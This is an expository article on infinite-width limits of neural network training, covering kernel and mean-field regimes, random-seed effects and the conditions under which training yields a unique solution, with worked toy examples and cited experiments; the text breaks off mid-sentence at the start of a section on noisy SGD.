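# Infinite-width limits of neural network training: when they guarantee a unique solution, and how mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning depart from them

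## Random starting weights, width and the meaning of a unique solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The starting weights come from a random number generator, so two runs of the same program on the same data usually produce different networks. Since 2018, mathematicians and physicists have proved that part of this difference disappears as a network's layers grow wider. The effects of the random starting weights average out, and at infinite width, under the right conditions, every run follows the same path.

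People often shorten these theorems to the claim that very wide networks "converge to a unique solution", a phrase that can mean at least four things. The basic theorems prove one of them, and toy examples with one or two weights show that the others do not follow.

### A network with one hidden layer

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The simplest architecture of interest has one hidden layer of N neurons, and N is its width. Neuron i takes the input x, forms a weighted sum wᵢ·x + bᵢ, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ (often max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit" or ReLU) and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. Write θᵢ for all the weights of neuron i and g(x; θᵢ) for its contribution. The network's prediction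 is the average

f(x) = (1/N) · [g(x; θ₁) + g(x; θ₂) + … + g(x; θ_N)].

The task is to make a training loss small, for instance the squared error (y − f(x))² averaged over examples with inputs x and correct answers y. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, which direction lowers the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The step size also goes by the name of learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with one example, or a small batch of them, at a time. In the version that Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analyse, a step of size s changes neuron i by

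2s · (y − f(x)) · ∇g(x; θᵢ),

where ∇g is the gradient of the neuron's contribution with respect to its own weights. The other neurons enter this formula only through f(x), which is an average over all of them. If that average is predictable, each neuron moves through predictable surroundings, and most of the theory grows out of this observation.

A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the same random choices. Experiments differ in which choices the seed controls. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations of the training images. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers language models at 5 sizes, with 10 seeds per size, and each seed sets both the starting weights and the data order. A claim that results are sensitive to the seed is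 therefore hard to interpret without knowing which choices the seed controlled.

### What width does to random numbers

Suppose that before training, each neuron's contribution to the output at a given input is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1. By the law of large numbers, the average over N neurons approaches zero as N grows. Its standard deviation is 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. Dividing the sum by √N instead of N keeps the standard deviation at 1 for every width, so widening the network does not bring the starting outputs from two random seeds closer together.

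The choice of divisor is part of what *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) defines as a parameterization, a rule for widening a network that covers the starting weights, the computation of the output and the size of the updates. Counting powers of N shows why the two divisors lead to different limits.

With 1/√N in front of the output, each neuron's gradient also carries a factor of 1/√N, so a training step moves each neuron by only about 1/√N. Each of the N moves enters the output with weight 1/√N, and they all reduce the error, so together they change the output by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. The change in the network's predictions therefore doesn't shrink as N grows, even though no single neuron changes noticeably. This is called the kernel limit, and a fixed quantity called the neural tangent kernel describes it.

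With 1/N in front, the gradient has a factor of 1/N, so the step size must grow by a factor of N to compensate. *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2022) includes this factor in its definition of gradient descent, and Mei and colleagues absorb it into s. Each neuron now moves by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the output again changes by N × 1/N × 1 = 1. This is the mean-field limit, in which the network keeps learning features. Its extension to deep networks is called maximal update parameterization, or μP.

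The choice of divisor also changes how the random seed affects the infinite-width limit. Under 1/N scaling, the starting function is zero everywhere at infinite width, as Simon and colleagues note. Under 1/√N scaling, the kernel does not depend on the starting weights, but the starting function does. Runs in the kernel limit therefore follow the same training dynamics from different starting functions, unless the designer sets the starting output to zero.

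### Four claims about uniqueness

"Training converges to a unique solution" can mean any of the following:

- *Deterministic trajectory*: up to a fixed training time, the path of learned functions does not depend on which random starting weights the run happened to get.
- *Unique minimizer*: exactly one function, or one distribution of weights, has the lowest training objective, and training ends there.
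- *Lowest loss*: training reaches zero loss, or the lowest loss the network can attain.
- *Agreement on new inputs*: two finished runs give the same outputs on inputs outside the training set.

Mei and colleagues describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. Their basic theorem is that, as N grows and the step size shrinks, this distribution follows the solution of a deterministic equation. Up to time T (the number of steps times the step size), the gap between the two is at most a constant times e^(CT) times roughly the square root of the larger of 1/N and the step size. Bach and Chizat state a version for very small steps, which says explicitly that the limiting equation has a unique solution for each starting distribution. The result does not show where that solution leads.

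A toy model with one variable shows how much it leaves undetermined. Let u be an average over N neurons, so it starts with a size of about 1/√N and a random sign. Suppose the training data constrain only u², through the loss ¼(u² − 1)², and the network's output on some new input is u. Gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate u − u³.

At infinite width u starts at exactly 0, where the rate is 0, and it stays there. The trajectory is deterministic, but its loss remains at ¼, although the two minimizers, u = 1 and u = −1, have zero loss. A network with 10,000 neurons starts near 0.01 or −0.01. If the start is positive, u is still only 0.027 at time 1, but it reaches 0.7 at time 4.6 and is within one percent of 1 at time 7. Half the seeds end at 1 and half at −1, with the same training loss and opposite answers on the new input. Widening the network to 100 million neurons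 only delays the time at which u reaches 0.7 from 4.6 to 9.2. A wide enough network keeps the runs in agreement up to any fixed time, but at any finite width they eventually split. Mei and colleagues do not expect that the factor e^(CT) can be improved in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics of this kind.

Two runs agree on new inputs for as long as the deterministic trajectory is a good approximation to both, because the trajectory determines the function's value at every input. This agreement fails when training continues after the approximation breaks down, as here, or when the two runs draw their starting weights from different distributions.

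Reaching the lowest loss does not guarantee a unique solution either. In *Learning theory from first principles*, Bach (2020) considers a linear model with more weights than observations, where infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly. For example, a model might have two weights and one training example, on which it predicts θ₁ + θ₂ and the right answer is 2. Every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 then fits exactly. Gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1). On a new input where the prediction is θ₁ − θ₂, these two solutions give 0 and 2. Bach shows that gradient descent from zero always reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so the solution is unique because of the algorithm and its starting point, not the loss alone.

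Actual networks can also follow a predictable path to a high loss. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons to distinguish two clouds of points in 320 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. They used an activation function that dips before it rises, and drew the starting weights at two different scales. One run ended with a small error and the other with a large one. The deterministic equation tracked both runs, so it is useful here for predicting the failure.

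Mei and colleagues prove that if every SGD step adds fresh random noise and pulls the weights towards zero, the limiting dynamics have exactly one stationary distribution and approach it from essentially any reasonable start. This distribution is the unique minimizer of the loss plus a penalty on large weights minus a multiple of the entropy, which measures how spread out the neurons are. Its loss without these extra terms can exceed the lowest attainable loss by an amount that grows with the noise.

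### Relabelling the neurons

Even then, the distribution of neurons is unique, but the list of weights is not. For example, a network might have two neurons without offsets, whose output and input weights are (1, 2) and (3, −1). Swapping the neurons changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Ten different neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which compute the same function. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the neurons in each layer of a deeper network can be reordered in the same way. Mean-field theory removes this redundancy by describing a layer by its distribution of neurons.

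The weights of two trained networks may be far apart only because their neurons are numbered differently. Averaging the weights of two such networks can also produce a different function. For example, averaging the network above with its swapped version gives two copies of the neuron (2, 0.5), which do not compute the original function. Researchers therefore often match the neurons as closely as possible before comparing weights. When Sharma and colleagues interpolated among three matched networks, the loss rose less along the way for wider networks.

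### Which randomness width can average away

A wide network averages over a random quantity when each neuron gets its own independent draw of it. Starting weights are drawn this way, but the other sources of randomness in a training run are not, at least not directly.

**Data order.** All neurons see the same example at the same step, so an unlucky batch pushes them all at once and adding neurons does not dilute it. Small steps do, because many examples then contribute to any given stretch of training. De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, worked this out for a continuous-time model of SGD. If the step size for each neuron shrinks as the network widens, the sampling noise vanishes in the limit. With a fixed step size, a random term survives in every neuron's path even at infinite width. (Their model gives each neuron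 separate noise, which is kinder than real SGD.)

At large but finite width, both kinds of randomness still affect the results. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, study smooth measured quantities such as a prediction or the loss. As the width N grows, N times the variance of such a quantity approaches the sum of two terms. One comes from the starting weights, and the other accumulates over training time. The second term is proportional to the average of one over the batch size, so doubling every batch size halves it.

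**Sampled outputs.** In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own outputs, which a reward function scores. Even an infinitely wide model only assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and a random draw picks one. That draw affects what the model later produces and learns from. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the final solution can depend on the strategies that the model explores early. Taking more samples per update would average out some of this randomness, but adding neurons would not.

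A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, explains that splitting the work differently across machines changes that order. One test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) put the effect on a single operation at 0.003%. Setting a random seed does not control this variation. In the software library used in that test, the only option was to switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15%. Training can amplify these small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

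The effect of rounding also depends on what one measures, because an aggregate score can stay nearly the same while individual outputs change. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs with every random choice fixed gave identical predictions on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors the weights diverged within 100 steps and a significant share of individual predictions differed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 repeats of an image generator with all seeds fixed, scored by FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when everything varied.

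In the same experiments, varying only the random noise in the generator's training method gave a standard deviation of 0.336, varying only the starting weights gave 0.294, and varying only the data order gave 0.221. The variance with everything varying was 0.192, less than the 0.248 obtained by adding the three separate variances. Similarly, for the image classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, varying any single source produced 60 to 75% of the full variance in test accuracy after one pass through the data. Fixing only the starting weights in networks of that size would therefore leave more than half of the variance.

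## The kernel limit, where training becomes linear regression

The kernel limit, which scales the network's output by 1/√N, is the infinite-width limit that mathematicians can solve most completely. For squared error, they have a formula for the trained network's prediction at every input, which also shows how much that prediction still depends on the random initialization.

### From one gradient step to the neural tangent kernel

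Take one training example with input x and right answer y, and let the loss be ½(y − f(x))². A gradient step of size s changes each weight θₚ by

s · (y − f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θₚ,

which is the step size times the error times the weight's effect on the output at x. The new weights also alter the output at any other input x*. For a small step, that output changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times its effect on f(x*):

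change in f(x*) = s · (y − f(x)) · K(x*, x), with K(x*, x) = Σₚ ∂f(x*)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x)/∂θₚ.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced K under that name, usually shortened to NTK. A kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how similar they are. If the error at x is 1, the step size is 0.1 and K(x*, x) is 0.6, a gradient step on x raises f(x*) by 0.06. The effects of several training examples add up.

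Every network has an NTK at every moment of training. In general it depends on the current weights, so it differs between seeds and changes as training goes on. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, show on a network with one hidden layer why both effects disappear. Without offsets and constant factors, the network is f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), and its kernel is

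K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x′) (x·x′)],

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights. Before training, K is an average over N independent neurons, so it lies within about 1/√N of a value that is the same for every seed. During training each neuron moves by only about 1/√N. Each term in the average then changes by about that much, and at infinite width K doesn't change at all.

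Jacot and colleagues prove both statements for networks of any fixed depth, letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. Their second theorem shows that K stays constant up to any finite time if the total error signal up to that time stays bounded, which holds under squared error because the error only shrinks.

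*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) removes the time limit for squared error. It compares the network with a linear approximation, which is the starting output plus the sum of each weight's change times that weight's initial effect on the output. This approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input. If the limiting kernel is positive definite, a condition explained below, and the training steps are small enough, the two outputs stay within about 1/√N of each other throughout training. The bound has no factor that grows with training time, like the e^(CT) in the mean-field theorem of Mei and colleagues, because the dynamics here shrink the errors.

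In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The kernel's relative change fell roughly as 1/N, faster than the bound requires. They also found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with dataset size, so more data requires a wider network to keep the gap small.

### The starting function is a random draw

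The starting function f₀, unlike K, still differs between seeds at infinite width. Each of its outputs is a sum of many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem the output's distribution across seeds approaches a normal distribution as N grows.

The starting outputs for several inputs also follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property for every finite list of inputs is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in 1994. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes his result and extends it to deep networks. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also treats the deep case, and notes that finite networks used in practice may already be very close to the limit.

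*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains why the argument also holds for deep networks. Given certain averages over the previous layer, a layer with normally distributed weights produces exactly normally distributed values at any width. Those averages are random, but their variance shrinks as one over the width and vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

### What the trained network predicts

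Let X be the list of n training inputs, y the list of correct answers and K(X, X) the n × n table of kernel values between the inputs. When K is constant and the steps are very small, the errors e = y − f(X) change at the rate −K(X, X)e, which is linear in e.

The errors split into n independent components, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue of K(X, X). If all the eigenvalues are greater than zero, K(X, X) is positive definite and every error shrinks to zero. If an eigenvalue is zero, training never corrects its component. For example, a ReLU network without offsets doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot output 1 at both x and 2x. Its 2 × 2 kernel table for these inputs has a zero eigenvalue.

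With a positive definite kernel, the final function is

f(x*) = f₀(x*) + K(x*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The second term is a linear regression that corrects the starting function's errors on the training set. Every training step adds a multiple of K(·, xᵢ) for each training input xᵢ, so the final function is f₀ plus a linear combination of these n functions. Only one set of coefficients fits all n answers, so the fit is unique once f₀ is known. Among all exact fits of the linear model, it also moves the network's weights least, which parallels Bach's result on gradient descent from zero.

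But f₀ is random. Suppose that there is one training input x with right answer 1, that K(x, x) = 1, and that a new input x* has K(x*, x) = 0.6. The formula becomes f(x*) = f₀(x*) + 0.6 · (1 − f₀(x)), and different starting values lead to different predictions:

| Starting value at x | Starting value at x* | Trained value at x | Trained value at x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 |
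| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

All three networks are infinitely wide and fit the training example exactly, yet their predictions at x* differ. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two inputs of length 1 at an angle of about 49 degrees have exactly these kernel values. The network's outputs for these inputs before training have variance 0.5 and covariance 0.36, so the trained prediction at x* has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5. The predictions in the first two rows are about one standard deviation below and above the mean, so differences of this size are ordinary.

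Experiments agree with this. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. The trained functions varied across random seeds by a very similar amount at both widths, close to the theoretical prediction. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each on 128 examples. The mean and spread of their predictions followed the theory throughout training.

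The formula describes the end of training, but some components of the error take very long to shrink. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The third component therefore takes 59 times as long as the first to shrink by the same factor, and hundreds of others have even smaller eigenvalues. If training stops early, the random starting function still affects predictions on the training set as well as on new inputs.

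### Conditions for a single answer

Setting the starting function f₀ to zero removes the remaining dependence on the seed. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes two ways to do this. One is to give every neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so the two cancel at the start but can move apart during training. The other is to train f(x) − f₀(x) instead of f(x), which leaves the kernel unchanged. The average prediction of many ordinary networks approaches the same answer, 0.6 in the example, because f₀ is zero on average.

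A network in the kernel limit then gives one answer at every input, whatever its seed, under these conditions:

- The limiting kernel is positive definite on the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues prove this for distinct inputs of length 1, if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial. For one hidden layer, Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, need only nonzero inputs of which none is a multiple of another.
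- The starting function is zero, or the designer subtracts it.
- The loss is strictly convex in the network's outputs and has a minimum. Squared error qualifies, although the same loss is far from convex in the weights.
- The learning rate is small. Each step multiplies an error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − sλ, so the component grows if sλ exceeds 2. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a step size below 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

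That theorem also assumes that every step uses the whole training set, so the order of the data can't affect the result. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet this assumption because it has no fixed training set.

A further condition, which the usual scaling satisfies automatically, is that no small group of neurons dominates the output. Caron and colleagues give each neuron its own fixed scale, so that some neurons keep a finite share of the output however wide the network becomes. A few random terms then dominate the average that forms the kernel, so the kernel stays random even at infinite width. Training still reaches zero loss with high probability, as long as part of the total scale is spread evenly over all the neurons. Separate runs can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still make different predictions on new inputs.

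A network does not have to be wide for its kernel to stay constant. Chizat and colleagues take any smooth model whose output starts at zero and multiply that output by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α to reach a given target. The model's departure from its linear approximation grows with the square of that movement, so after multiplication by α, the departure in the output is about α × (1/α)² = 1/α. They call this lazy training. A small network can train lazily, but its kernel will still depend on the seed, because K becomes deterministic only when it is averaged over many neurons.

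When the sum over N neurons is multiplied by a factor α(N), training becomes lazy if N · α(N) grows without bound as N increases. This holds for α(N) = 1/√N but not for α(N) = 1/N.

### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum

Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. This loss is convex in the network's outputs, but if each training input has a single right label, it has no minimum, because greater confidence in that label always lowers it further.

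In the example with one training input, let a positive output mean the right class, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−f(x))). With very small steps, f(x) then grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^(f(x))), so it increases roughly as the logarithm of time. If the initial function is zero, the output at x* is 2.7 at time 100 and 5.5 at time 10,000. The function never settles, so the prediction depends on when training stops. With the two random starts in the table, the outputs at x* end up 1.1 apart, the same gap as under squared error, but both keep growing, so the two runs eventually assign x* to the same class.

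The linear approximation can also become less accurate over long training. When Lee and colleagues trained on the full set of handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, some outputs grew indefinitely. If the approximation had already deviated from the network before this growth began, it became much worse late in training.

### A unique solution in variational inference

A NeurIPS 2024 result comes closest to the literal claim that wide networks converge to a unique solution. It concerns variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. A typical task is to infer a hidden quantity from data, such as the angle by which someone rotated a set of images. A neural network maps the data to the parameters of a simple distribution over that quantity, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

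The most common training objective for this, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, can have many local optima. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, by McNamara, Loper and Regier, studies a different objective, the average mismatch (forward Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution and the network's. Computing its gradient requires only simulated pairs of hidden quantities and data. If the simple distribution belongs to an exponential family, as normal distributions do, the objective is strictly convex in the network's output function, so at most one function can minimise it. McNamara and colleagues assume that such a function exists, an assumption that fails for cross-entropy on single labels.

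Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and output weights that start at zero, so the initial function f₀ is zero. It assumes that the data come from a closed and bounded region and that the limiting kernel is positive definite. Then for any tolerance ε there is a training time at which the loss, in the limit of infinite width, is within ε of its minimum. In the proof, the training time is chosen first, long enough for the limiting dynamics to get that close. The width is then chosen large enough for the network to follow those dynamics until that time. Because the objective averages over everything the simulator can produce, its minimiser is unique at essentially all of those inputs. With a finite training set, a random f₀ can persist at inputs the data don't cover.

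In a small test problem, a network of width 1,024 performed almost identically to its linear approximation, while narrower networks showed a larger difference. McNamara and colleagues also tested networks that do not meet the theorem's conditions. In one task, the network had to infer the positions of five clusters in the right order. The observations are equally likely under any order, so only prior knowledge of roughly where each cluster lies determines which order is right. Across 100 seeds, training with the convex objective always led to the right order, while training with the ELBO did so only two or three times.

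### Features that cannot change

The kernel is constant because the features, the quantities that hidden neurons compute from an input, remain fixed at their random initial values. Training only changes how the network combines the output's initial responses to changes in each weight. If the correct output depends on a few directions in a high-dimensional input, training cannot align the neurons' weights with those directions.

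Chizat and colleagues tested this on data generated by a three-neuron "teacher" network with 100-dimensional inputs. As they widened the trained network, 1/√N scaling gave poor results on new inputs, while 1/N scaling kept the test error fairly close to zero. They then compared standard and linearised versions of two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The standard versions classified 89.7% and 91.0% of test images correctly, and the linearised versions 61.7% and 56.7%. Older linear methods, whose features are not learned, had reached 82 to 84%.

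The linearised classifiers also got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images right, although they had enough weights to fit all of them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, where some eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding errors barely shrink in any practical training time. They also mention a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, so some of the gap comes from the architecture.

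Lee and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in this regime. In their experiments, a wide image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer closely followed its linear approximation on all of CIFAR-10. But they used learning rates small enough for the theory to apply, so their results show only that a network *can* train this way, not that the most accurate ones do. The comparison by Chizat and colleagues is more informative about accuracy, and it indicates that the kernel limit describes modern networks poorly, since they owe much of their performance to learned features. Scaling the output by 1/N lets the features change during training, but K then changes too, so the regression formula no longer holds.

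## The mean-field limit of networks with one hidden layer

For networks with 1/N scaling, mathematicians describe training by an equation for the whole population of neurons.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The network's prediction is the average of g(x; θᵢ) over its N neurons. Let ρ be the distribution of the neurons' weights, which puts a share 1/N at each θᵢ. The same prediction is then

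f(x) = ∫ g(x; θ) ρ(dθ).

The formula is also well defined when ρ is a smooth density, which describes an infinitely wide network. Mei and colleagues prove that, for squared error and under mild conditions, the lowest loss possible with N neurons exceeds the lowest loss possible with any distribution by at most a constant divided by N.

The prediction is linear in ρ. If half the neurons follow ρ₁ and half follow ρ₂, the output is midway between the outputs of the two distributions. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so the loss is convex in ρ, meaning that the loss of a half-and-half mixture is never higher than the average of the two losses. The loss is not convex in the weights. For example, averaging the weights of the network with neurons (1, 2) and (3, −1) with those of its swapped version gave a different function, whereas mixing their distributions changes nothing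 because both networks have the same ρ.

Convexity alone excludes the toy model in which half the seeds ended at u = 1 and half at u = −1, because its loss, ¼(u² − 1)², is not convex in the average u.

### The transport equation

Gradient descent moves each neuron in the direction that reduces the error. With very small steps, and with time measured so that constant factors disappear, a neuron with weights θ has the velocity

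v(θ) = average over the data of (y − f(x)) · ∇g(x; θ).

This is the downhill direction, −∇Ψ, on a landscape Ψ(θ; ρ) whose height at θ is minus the average of (y − f(x)) · g(x; θ). The height is the rate at which half the squared error changes when one adds a small amount of neurons with weights θ. One part of Ψ pulls neurons toward weights whose output correlates with y, and the other pushes them away from weights whose output correlates with the network's current output f(x). As the neurons move, f changes, and so does Ψ.

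Neurons neither appear nor vanish during training. The share of neurons in a region of weight space therefore changes only when neurons cross its boundary, and the flow at any point is the density times the velocity. This gives the transport equation, also called the mean-field equation:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv) = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ),

where ∇· is the divergence, the net outflow from a point. Mathematicians call its solution a Wasserstein gradient flow. It lowers the loss as steeply as possible if the distance between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other.

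The equation has exactly one solution for each starting distribution if the velocity is Lipschitz, which means that a change in θ or ρ changes the velocity by at most a constant times the size of that change. The gap between two solutions then grows at a rate of at most a constant times its size, so solutions with the same starting distribution are identical. Without this condition, there can be more than one solution. For example, a quantity u that starts at 0 and changes at the rate 2√u can either stay at 0 or grow as t².

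ReLU neurons violate the condition because their gradient jumps where the ReLU's input crosses zero. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) avoids the jump by rewriting each input weight as a signed square.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and separately Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, also derived this limit in 2018. According to *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019), Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also analysed training in discrete steps. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden showed that the network's output converges in the long run, but not that the distribution of neurons does.

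### Propagation of chaos

The starting weights of the neurons are independent draws from a distribution ρ₀. During training, the neurons influence one another through f, so they stop being independent. But as N grows, the influence of any one neuron on another disappears. At a fixed time t, any fixed group of neurons, say ten, behaves like independent draws from ρₜ, the solution of the transport equation. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos, because the initial independence ("chaos") carries over to later times.

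To prove it, Mei and colleagues compare each neuron with an imaginary copy. The copy starts from the same weights, but its velocity comes from ρₜ instead of the actual network. The copies don't influence one another, so they stay exactly independent. A neuron drifts away from its copy for three reasons:

- training moves in steps, not continuously;
- each step uses one example, not the average over the data;
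- N neurons only approximate the distribution ρₜ.

Each error is small, but a neuron that has drifted also has a slightly different velocity, so the errors compound, which produces the factor e^(CT) in the bound. The width must also be much larger than D, the number of weights per neuron, and the step size much smaller than 1/D.

A histogram of all the neurons therefore looks nearly the same with each random seed, even though each individual neuron ends up in a different place. Mei and colleagues checked this by training 800 neurons on two clouds of points in 40 dimensions, with the same centre but standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.2. These data look the same from every direction, so the transport equation reduces to one for the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The histograms of these lengths during SGD closely matched the numerical solution of the reduced equation.

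### How training can get stuck

Mei and colleagues point out that training does not in general find the lowest loss, even though the loss is convex in ρ. Convexity guarantees that the loss falls along the straight path from the current distribution to a better one. But that path removes neurons from one place and creates them in another, whereas training can only move them continuously. In the extreme case where all neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so even an infinitely wide network can compute only what a single neuron computes.

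Training stops when the landscape Ψ is flat at every neuron's position. The loss is the lowest possible only if every neuron is also at the lowest point of Ψ. Training can therefore stop with all the neurons at local minima of Ψ, even though Ψ has a lower minimum elsewhere.

### The Chizat–Bach argument

Chizat and Bach prove that training reaches the lowest loss under these conditions:

- The loss is convex and smooth in the network's output.
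- Neurons scale in a simple way. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron by c multiplies its contribution by c². For a sigmoid neuron, whose activation function is bounded, only the output weight scales like this, and it multiplies the contribution by c.
- The starting distribution leaves no direction unexplored. For neurons that scale as c², it is enough that the starting weights cover a whole sphere around the origin. For sigmoid neurons, it can consist of neurons with output weight zero and every possible combination of input weights.
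- The landscape satisfies a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach consider unimportant in practice.
- The distribution ρₜ converges to some limit as training continues.

The proof is by contradiction. If the limit did not have the lowest loss, the scaling property would make Ψ negative in some directions, so adding neurons in those directions would lower the loss. Any neuron already pointing that way grows. If neurons scale as c², its size increases at least exponentially, until its contribution pushes the distribution away from the supposed limit. Such neurons always exist because training moves the neurons continuously, so it can distort their initial covering of the sphere but cannot leave a gap in finite time.

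This escape can take a long time. If the neurons in the neglected directions contribute a billionth of the output and their contribution grows as e^(0.2t), they become important only at about t = 104. A finite network may have no neurons in those directions. When Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks to imitate a network of four neurons, a network with five neurons failed, while networks with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several synthetic problems, they found that having slightly more neurons than the target was enough.

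Unlike the bound with e^(CT), their theorem also covers a finite network that trains forever. As in the proof by McNamara and colleagues, one picks the training time first and then a large enough width. With exact gradients and very small steps, the loss never rises, so it stays close to the minimum after that time.

The main gap is the last condition, that the distribution converges, which Chizat and Bach assume without proof. They consider a failure to converge unexpected but could not rule it out. A proof would have to show that neurons do not drift to infinity and bound how flat the loss becomes near its stationary points.

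The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, report that none was known for general settings. They cite a result by Wojtowytsch and E showing that, for training on the full data distribution, the rate can deteriorate severely as the input dimension grows if the target function is known only to have a bounded slope.

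Others have extended the argument to deeper architectures. *Global Optimality of Elman-type RNNs in the Mean-Field Regime* (Agazzi, Lu and Mukherjee, 2023) extends it to recurrent networks, which process sequences, but the starting weights there must be more varied than independent random draws.

### Several distributions can share the lowest loss

The loss is convex in ρ but not strictly convex, so the Chizat–Bach theorem does not guarantee a unique final distribution. For example, take a network of linear neurons, g(x; θ) = θx, with one training example x = 1 and target 1. Its output at x = 1 is the mean weight m, and every neuron has the same velocity, 1 − m. Training therefore shifts the distribution until its mean is 1, without changing its shape. Neurons that all start at 0 all end at 1, while neurons that start with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 end with a normal distribution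 of mean 1 and variance 1. Both final distributions have zero loss and compute the same function.

ReLU networks have a similar freedom. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and offset by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged (Xodarev, 2025, *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*).

For many purposes only the function the network computes matters, and squared error is strictly convex in that function. Suppose the network trains on fresh examples, so that the loss is an average over the whole data distribution. If a run's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by δ, its outputs differ from the best function's by at most √δ in root mean square over that distribution. Two runs that each have an excess loss of 0.0001 therefore differ by at most 0.02. The bound applies to new inputs from the same distribution, even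 if the runs started from different distributions of weights. If the network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, the bound applies only to those examples, and the runs can disagree on other inputs.

### Adding noise makes the minimizer unique

The noisy version of SGD, which also pulls the weights towards zero, removes the remaining freedom in the distribution. Its limit at infinite width and small steps is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. It minimises the free energy

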